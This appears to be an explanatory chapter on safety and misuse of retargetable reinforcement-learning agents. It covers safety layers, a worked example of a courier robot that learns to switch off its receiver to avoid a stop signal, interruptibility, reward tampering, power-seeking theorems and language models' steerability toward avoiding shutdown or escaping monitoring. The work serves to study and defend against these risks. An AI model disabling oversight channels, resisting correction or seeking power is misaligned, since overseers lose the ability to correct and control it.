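Engineers often enforce safety limits with a second controller that checks each action and overrides any that would lead to an unsafe state. The overseer can then change the agent's reward weights without changing the check.

In *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024) trained agents alongside a backup controller of this kind. A simulated satellite had to inspect another satellite without colliding with it or wasting fuel. The backup altered unsafe manoeuvres as little as possible, and the agent received a small penalty for each step on which the backup intervened. Among agents trained for one fixed objective, average fuel use ended up at 10.9 for the successor-feature agent and 191.8 for a standard algorithm. An agent that accepted changing weights averaged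 29.5.

Without the backup controller, the two kinds of agent used similar amounts of fuel, so successor features seem to help an agent work efficiently with a controller that can overrule it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the successor-feature agent had about 26 times as many parameters. Cannon and colleagues report fuel use and inspection scores rather than safety violations, so their results do not show that the combination was safer.

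Better evidence about violations comes from Tölle, Gruner and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases*. They worked with large pretrained models that control robots in response to text commands, and passed each proposed action through a safety layer called ATACOM:

$$u=B(s)\,\hat u+d(s)+e(s)$$

Here û is the action the model proposes in state s, and u is the action the robot carries out. The matrix B reshapes the proposed action so that the robot moves along the edge of the permitted region instead of across it. The term d compensates for motion that would happen without any action, and e pushes the robot back if a disturbance has carried it over the edge. The layer can update 60 times a second, while the model proposes 15 actions a second, so the layer can react between the model's decisions.

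On a physical robot arm that put fruit and balls into a box, every run with the layer was safe. Without it, the arm often hit the table or knocked over obstacles. The layer slightly lowered the success rate in two tasks and raised it in the easiest one, where avoiding the table improved the grip. Successful runs took 25 seconds on average with the layer and 23 without it. In a simulated air hockey task, tested over 500 episodes, the layer kept the model within its limits at every stage of fine-tuning tested, while the unprotected model kept breaking them. This is close to what an overseer needs, because the limits held while the policy changed.

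The guarantee assumes that the layer has the robot's true state and an accurate model of how actions affect it, and that someone has written each limit as a smooth formula. Such a formula is easy to write for a fence, since it is the distance to the fence, but hard to write for a rule like "don't frighten the visitors." In the arm experiments, Tölle and colleagues drew the boxes around obstacles themselves, so the layer protected only what they had marked.

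A layer can also make the agent's predictions wrong. If the courier learned its successor features without the layer, then on the morning of the urgent medicine, with no penalty for entries, it still expects 43.1 points from the left turn. It drives to the yard, the layer stops it at the boundary, and it keeps trying, just as it did at the locked gate, so the medicine doesn't arrive. Training the base policies with the layer on avoids this, because the stored totals then show that the left turn delivers nothing.

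Some guarantees concern a different sort of transfer. In Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, "zero-shot" means that a policy trained on a simplified model of a machine controls the full machine without more training. The objective stays the same. For a drone, the policy decides on thrust and tilt as if the drone could tilt instantly, and an ordinary controller then makes the real drone follow. If the policy stays safe in the simplified model with probability at least 1 − δ, the probability that the real drone stays safe for the whole flight is at least

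$$1-\delta-\frac{L}{1-\alpha}\left(e_0+\beta D\right)$$

L measures how strongly a tilt error affects the drone's movement, and e₀ is the tilt error at the start. A fraction α of each error carries over to the next step, D limits the total change in the commanded tilt, and β (unrelated to the risk setting above) is the error added by each unit of change. For example, if δ is 0.025, L is 0.1, α and β are both 0.5, e₀ is 0 and D is 1, the guarantee falls from 97.5 to 87.5 per cent. If D is 10 and the other values are unchanged, there is no guarantee.

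The theorem also requires that the drone's position does not affect how it tilts, and that the simplified model is correct whenever the drone tilts as commanded. Rabiei and colleagues simulated flights from 100 starting points with each controller setting. Failures occurred only with settings that made the controller both slow and poorly damped, and these settings also produced the largest tilt errors. An overseer who changed the drone's objective would get a different policy, perhaps one with more abrupt commands, and would have to establish δ and D again.

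### Would the agent resist the change?

A limit is of little use if the agent can stop the overseer from setting it. Suppose the overseer sends new weights by radio, and the courier robot can switch off its receiver, which takes one step and one unit of energy. Under the weights (10, −1, 0), turning left is worth 7.1, while switching off the receiver first is worth −1 + 0.9 × 7.1 = 5.39. The robot therefore leaves the receiver on, because switching it off only uses time and energy. Blocking new weights adds no value in this calculation because the stored values are computed as if the objective will stay the same until the trip ends.

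This depends on how the designer trained the robot. Suppose that on half of the training trips, a signal after the first step instructs the robot to stand still until the trip ends. If training includes what happens after the signal but scores it by the old objective, the left turn with the receiver on is worth only −1 + 0.9 × (½ × 9 + ½ × 0) = 3.05. Switching off the receiver is still worth 5.39, because the signal can then no longer stop the delivery. The robot therefore learns to switch off the receiver, even though the objective includes no reward for disobeying the signal.

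Scoring each step by the weights in force at that step doesn't remove the problem. Standing still gives zero reward under an instruction to stand still, so the left turn is again worth 3.05. If the signal instead raised the parcel weight to 50, the left turn would be worth 25.1, and the robot would have a reason to seek out the signal. An agent scored this way favours switching to objectives that give high reward.

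Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions. After the courier's first step, the Q-learning update uses the value of the best next action under the old objective, which is 9, even if the robot stood still. The left turn therefore keeps its value of 7.1. Sarsa, a related algorithm, uses the value of the action the agent actually took, so it can learn to avoid interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to modify it to prevent this.

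Successor features inherit this protection if their update uses the next action the base policy would have chosen. Universal networks do too, because each update uses the same weights for the current and next steps. The protection fails when the interruption is part of the environment. Orseau and Armstrong describe a robot that gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them indoors, but its owner carries it inside whenever it rains. The robot learns to prefer sorting because going out often leads to being carried back. A courier that staff stop by hand could similarly learn to avoid them, even with Q-learning. Orseau and Armstrong's proofs also cover behavior after unlimited experience, which a neural network trained for a fixed time may not match.

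*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) considers another form of this issue, in which an agent that plans might alter its own reward function. One remedy is for the agent to judge plans by its present reward function, so that it gains nothing by switching to one that is easier to satisfy. But if the agent predicts that a changed reward function would change its later behaviour, it has a reason to stop the overseer from changing the present one. This incentive disappears if the agent plans as though it will keep its present objective.

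In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) discuss a drawback of ignoring future changes. An agent that is indifferent to being switched has no reason to keep the switch working. The courier would not disable its receiver, but it would take a slightly shorter route through a tunnel with no signal, or leave a broken receiver unrepaired. It also wouldn't prepare for a change, so new weights might arrive when it was already halfway across the yard. The designer could add a feature for time spent out of radio contact, but the robot would again accept losing contact whenever the other features outweighed it. A rule in the safety layer that stops the robot when it loses the signal would apply whatever the weights were.

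The argument from fixed weights is weaker for language models. Their training text contains many descriptions of people changing or shutting down AI systems, so a model can predict such a change even if its tuning never included one. The courier's overseer can check the stored values to see whether switching off the receiver ever scores higher than leaving it on, and can use a simulator to test whether new weights take effect at every stage of a trip, including inside the yard.

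## Preventing misuse of agents that are easy to redirect

A robot that accepts new weights at any point in a trip will accept harmful ones just as readily. When the courier robot set out with a full load, the overseer's weights were (1, −0.2, −3), and the robot turned right to avoid the yard. Changing the sign of the third weight gives these values.

| Turn, and policy followed afterwards | Value at (1, −0.2, −3) | Value at (1, −0.2, +3) |
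|---|---|---|
| Left, then A | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| Right, then A | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Left, then B | 2.8 | 8.8 |
| Right, then B | 5.4 | 5.4 |

The robot now turns left and heads for the yard. It drives as skilfully as before because the networks that predict parcels, energy and yard entries are unchanged. The GPI guarantee also covers the new objective, so whoever changed the sign can expect at least 13.6 points under the new weights, though that route scores only 1.6 under the overseer's weights.

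If a robot stores only one policy, anyone who wanted to misuse it in this way would have to retrain it or steer it by hand.

### Four ways it can happen

A dispatcher authorised to set the weights could misuse them, for example by sending the robot into the yard to deliberately get in a colleague's way. An outsider may gain the same control by stealing a password or exploiting a flaw in the control software.

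Someone may also misdirect an agent by mistake. For instance, optimistic linear support records costs as negative numbers, so a penalty of 3 points per yard entry has a weight of +3. If a person copies that weight to a robot that counts entries as positive numbers, the robot gains 3 points for each entry instead of losing them.

Finally, the designer may publish the trained network. Anyone can then run a copy on their own robot with whatever task weights they like.

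A safeguard that works in one of these cases may be useless in another. A warning on the screen will stop a dispatcher from making most honest mistakes, but a malicious dispatcher will click past it. A password check won't stop either dispatcher, since both have passwords. Someone with a private copy of the network can delete any check that comes with it.

### Evidence from robots and from other software

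As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented an attack on an agent that uses successor features, GPI or a forward-backward model. This is only weakly reassuring, because few such agents operate outside laboratories. *When the World Lies* (2026) reports the closest result, in which tampering with a learned model of the environment disabled an agent even when it trained on that model for a different objective.

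Security flaws could let outsiders take control of robots. The Hacker News (2022) reported five flaws in Aethon's TUG robots, which carry medication and supplies around hospitals. Nothing suggests that these robots use successor features. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that the flaws could "allow full control of robot functions". Aethon has since fixed them, and CyberScoop's *Hospital hallway robots get patches for potentially serious bugs* reported that there was no evidence anyone had exploited them. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reported that researchers disclosed a flaw in September 2025 that allowed a complete takeover of several Unitree robots. One of them was the G1, the humanoid that *BFM-Zero* controlled with a pretrained model.

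An attacker with full control of a robot can already drive it remotely, so an adjustable objective helps the attacker little if there is only one robot, but more if there are many. CyberScoop quotes an estimate that most hospitals using TUGs have two to three dozen of them. Steering thirty robots by hand takes many people, but one person could redirect all thirty by sending them the same three numbers.

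The evidence about reversed objectives comes from other kinds of system, so it applies to the courier only by analogy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes the closest parallel, an accident at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model to continue stories in a cheerful tone when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for departing from the reference model, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

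This was an unintentional mistake during training, and it shows that a system with a reversed objective can still be competent. A courier would go wrong faster, because its behaviour can change at its next decision, without a training run that anyone could inspect first.

In a second case, authorised users deliberately reversed the software's goal. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment at a company whose software searches for new medicines and normally penalises toxicity. To prepare a conference talk about misuse, the company made the software reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had proposed a large number of highly toxic molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Nobody made any of them. The software could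 search for toxic molecules only because its designers had trained it to recognise them so that it could avoid them, and the courier's yard feature has the same double use.

Criminals are already redirecting AI agents on a large scale. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that attackers were using agent software that other people wrote for organisations to test their own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC has seen such attacks increase since September, helped by cheap open models and illegal resellers of model access. The attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, and the NCSC thinks good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it saw.

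These agents follow instructions and have no task weights, so this is again an analogy. But the report applies directly to how the courier receives its weights. The NCSC says attackers can now find a forgotten key or an unprotected programming interface within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years. An interface that accepts the courier's three weights from anyone on the site's network is unprotected in this way.

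### The argument that retargetable agents seek power

All of these cases start with a person's bad aim or bad number. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) describe a risk that requires neither. They argue that if a decision-making process is retargetable, most of its possible settings lead to behaviour that keeps options open, and that in capable agents this could mean taking power from people.

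Their first example is Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player's character through a maze. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a ghost catches Pac-Man at once, or he survives and reaches either a cherry or an apple. An agent that values the ghost ending at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0 lets the ghost catch him. But only two of the six ways to assign these values give the 10 to the ghost ending, and under the other four the agent keeps Pac-Man alive.

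To generalise this, let p(X | θ) be the probability that an agent brings about one of the outcomes in a set X when its parameters are θ. The agent is retargetable from set A to set B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the parameters turns every preference for A into a preference for B:

$$p(A\mid\theta)>p(B\mid\theta)\ \Longrightarrow\ p(B\mid\phi\cdot\theta)>p(A\mid\phi\cdot\theta)$$

Suppose n different rearrangements each turn any parameter setting that favours A into one that favours B, and never produce the same setting twice. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A, because each setting that favours A is matched with n settings of its own that favour B. In the Pac-Man example, A contains only the ghost, B contains the two fruits, and n is 2.

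Surviving leaves Pac-Man more places to go. Turner and Tadepalli call this seeking power, which roughly means moving to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of rewards. The theorem covers optimal agents, but also agents that learn by trial and error and even one that picks an ending at random. It doesn't cover a "stubborn" agent that brings about the same outcome whatever its parameters.

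"Retargetable" therefore describes how parameters map to outcomes, regardless of speed. A training process that takes a month for each new reward can be as retargetable as an agent that responds in a second. In Turner and Tadepalli's main application, the training process is retargetable, and the policy it produces seeks power.

That application is another video game, Montezuma's Revenge. Its reward, much like the courier's, is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets that the player holds at the end. A standard deep Q-network never learns to leave the first room, so changing the weights cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. An algorithm that explores better can fetch a sword from another room, so changing the weights can make it leave the first one. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, and will eventually produce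 agents that seek power over people.

### Testing the argument on the courier

The definition can also apply to an agent that receives its weights after training. Here θ is w, and the outcomes are the two turns at the junction. The courier turns right under all six ways of assigning the weights 1, −0.2 and −3 to its three features, and left under all six ways of assigning 1, −0.2 and +3. Rearranging either set of weights doesn't change the turn, but changing the sign of the 3 does. The courier is easy to redirect, but at this junction it isn't retargetable in Turner and Tadepalli's sense, and their theorem predicts no tendency in either direction.

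The result is different for an agent whose reward can single out any state. Suppose the robot can finish the day at any of nine doors or switched off at the depot, and only the final state counts. If the ten outcomes have ten different rewards, being switched off is best in only a tenth of the ways to assign them. The theorem applies with n = 9, and under most rewards the robot does better by staying on. A behavioural foundation model is closer to this case than the courier, because it accepts a reward for every state in its data.

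In one respect, the argument applies better to these agents than to the ones Turner and Tadepalli had in mind. They point out that a trained network may not pursue the reward it was trained on. An agent that uses GPI multiplies its predictions by the weights at every decision, so it pursues the reward those weights define, except where its predictions are wrong.

Even so, counting arrangements doesn't predict what an agent will do, because a reward that no one would choose counts as much as the one the overseer sets. The theorem also requires that the rearranged parameters be allowed, and an overseer who permits only negative weights on yard entries rules many of them out. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world.

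Staying switched on is also far short of taking control of people. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the philosopher Sharadin's objection that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than a moderate amount. They reply that extreme power would serve goals that have no limit in time or space, and that a sufficiently capable agent could gather power while also pursuing its goal more directly. The courier has three actions and an objective that ends with each trip, so it would gain very little from power. An agent with many more actions and an objective that never ends would be a greater worry, however slowly its overseer could change that objective.

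### How much easy redirection adds to the risk

The span of an agent's features limits misuse as well as legitimate use. No choice of weights will make the courier follow a particular employee, because none of its features records who is nearby. This protects agents with a few hand-written features from some misuse, but the protection doesn't extend to the features that exist to prevent harm. It also shrinks as agents become more general. A forward-backward model computes its task vector as an average of rewards, so anyone who has the vector for an objective can get the vector for its opposite by reversing the sign of every entry.

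Another reply is that agents that follow instructions already pose this risk, and in a worse form, since a sentence can express far more than three numbers can. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) measured how far a short addition to the prompt changes a language model's answers in 76 scenarios involving behaviour such as avoiding shutdown or escaping monitoring. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave worrying answers 82 per cent of the time when the addition stressed finishing the task without interruption, and 3 per cent of the time when it demanded openness and obedience to human overrides. That gap of 79 percentage points is too large to put down to noise, but the models only wrote answers, another model marked them, and there was no test without an addition, so the figures are weak evidence of how these models would act by default.

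Hoscilowicz distinguishes authorised steerability, which lets builders get the behaviour they intend, from unauthorised steerability, which lets attackers get behaviour the builders have forbidden. Safety requires high authorised steerability and security requires low unauthorised steerability, but at present the two tend to rise together. *The AI Alignment Paradox* (2024) similarly argues that the better people align a model with their values, the easier it may become to turn the model against them. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, writing about hypothetical AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work, see a tradeoff between misalignment and misuse that depends on the technique and the setting, and they think some methods might reduce one danger without increasing the other.

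The courier fits this pattern. If it ignored its weights, nobody could misuse it through them, but the overseer couldn't correct it either. Successor features therefore don't create a new kind of danger, but they lack a partial defence that language models have, which is the ability to refuse. Even under the first kind of prompt, the Qwen3 model declined on safety grounds 13 per cent of the time. GPI will multiply ψ by any w, so the designer has to add a check outside the agent.

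The most persuasive reply is that easy redirection also makes correction fast. Once the overseer notices that the robot is entering the yard, restoring the old weights corrects its behavior at the next decision, whereas a badly retrained robot might be out of service for weeks. The main delay is then in noticing. If the robot makes ten trips a day and enters the yard twice on each, and staff read the gate counter every evening, there will be 20 entries before anyone acts. An alarm on the gate would reduce that to one. But fast correction can't undo an injury, and it doesn't help if the intruder has also locked the overseer out or if the robot is running someone else's copy of the network.

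### Limits on the weights and on who can set them

Researchers do not seem to have tested most of the following safeguards on such agents, so the case for them rests on reasoning and on ordinary computer security.

The simplest safeguard is a permitted range for w. A robot that rejects any yard weight above −2 will reject +3, whoever sends it. But limiting each weight separately is not enough, because a high enough parcel weight can still outweigh the yard penalty, as it did on the morning of the urgent medicine. The limit should therefore apply to the ratio of the two. At the junction in the table, the yard route gains at most one extra parcel per entry, so requiring the yard penalty to exceed the parcel weight keeps the robot out, provided that energy never has a positive weight.

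An overseer can check a whole range of weights by checking only its corners. Each value in the table is a weighted sum, so a row with the highest value at every corner also has the highest value everywhere inside the range. Suppose the parcel weight may lie between 0.8 and 1.2, the energy weight between −0.25 and −0.1, and the yard weight between −10 and −2. Turning right and then following policy A has the highest value at all eight corners of this range. The overseer would have to repeat the check in other states, and the result is only as reliable as the predictions. The check also fails for a universal network, because its predictions change with w. If the features are learned and have no names, nobody can say what range would be safe, so it makes more sense to limit the ratings from which the agent fits its weights.

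The check has to run on the robot, in a part of the software that the sender of the weights can't edit. Otherwise an outsider who breaks into the control system can remove it. Even a protected check covers only the objective, so enforcing the fence also requires a safety layer that stops the robot at the boundary whatever the weights are.

Authentication is necessary to confirm who is sending the weights, but the system must also check what that sender is allowed to change. *From Perception to Action*, a blog post by the security company VicOne, describes a flaw that a researcher disclosed in August 2025 in the management platform of Pudu Robotics, whose delivery robots work in restaurants, hotels and hospitals. The platform required users to log in but reportedly didn't check whether they were allowed to control a particular robot, so a logged-in attacker could have redirected deliveries.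 The courier should have even narrower permissions, set for individual weights, because a dispatcher who needs to change the parcel weight every morning doesn't need to change the yard weight.

A log of every change may deter a malicious dispatcher who fears being caught, but it won't block the change. It is mainly useful for correcting harmful changes, because it shows which weights were in use before the trouble started. The log should record the sender, the old and new weights, and the predicted feature totals. It should be stored on a separate machine so that someone who takes over the robot can't erase it.

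Requiring a second person to approve each change makes it harder for one dispatcher to do harm alone and gives the reviewer a chance to catch mistakes. This works only if the reviewer can see what the numbers mean. A reviewer could easily approve "+3" without thinking, but would be more likely to question "2 yard entries per trip", a figure the stored successor features supply immediately. Approval also takes time. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports a warning from the NCSC and its partner agencies that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review. If another program adjusts the courier's weights every few minutes, people will soon approve the changes without checking them. They should instead approve a range of weights and let the program make changes within it.

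One person should be able to undo a change. After the reversed reward at OpenAI, Ziegler and colleagues suggested a mechanism like the cord in Toyota's factories that lets any worker halt the production line. It would have let anyone rating texts stop the training. Anyone at the courier robot's site could likewise have a button that restores the last approved weights. This is often better than a button that stops the robot, because a hospital robot may be carrying someone's medicine.

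Simulation can catch what the predicted totals miss, such as a route that becomes attractive only halfway through a trip. If the robot makes 1,000 simulated trips under the new weights without entering the yard, the overseer can be 95 per cent confident that it would enter on fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such trips. The simulator needs protection too, since *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows that a malicious simulator can compromise an agent that trains in it. A simulator used only for testing cannot alter the agent, but someone who tampers with it could make dangerous weights look safe. There may not be time to simulate 1,000 trips before an urgent change, which is a reason to approve a few sets of emergency weights in advance.

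### What to leave out and what to release

A designer could try to prevent misuse by omitting the features a harmful objective would need. This works for information the overseer will never want, such as the identity of people near the robot. But omitting the third feature has the same effect as giving it a weight of zero, so the robot crosses the yard even when its instructions are innocent. It is better to keep the feature and fix its weight, or to accept only the size of the penalty and have the robot's own code make it negative.

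Hoscilowicz discusses a counterpart for language models, which is to remove a dangerous capability from the network so that no one can use it later. Removing a base policy from the courier would achieve less, as the earlier harmful-exit example showed.

None of the checks on who sets w works once the network is published. Hoscilowicz considers two technical remedies: encryption that lets people run a model but not modify it, which is still far too slow for large networks, and models that break when retrained, which are at best a deterrent. The second would not help with the courier, since changing w involves no retraining. The only widely used protection is to keep the network on the owner's servers and let people use it through an online interface, where the owner can watch for misuse and add new checks. King's College London reports that the drug-discovery researchers also recommended such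 interfaces, along with a hotline for reporting misuse to the authorities.

Staged release builds on this. The owner gives access first to a few trusted users, then to more people through the interface, and publishes the network last, if at all. The owner can reverse every stage except publication. A designer who wants to share a working courier sooner could train a separate network to imitate it under one approved set of weights, and publish only that network. The copy would contain a policy but no successor features, so a recipient who wanted a different objective would have to retrain it. Honest recipients would also be unable to correct it quickly, which may be too great a drawback if their sites have yards in different places.
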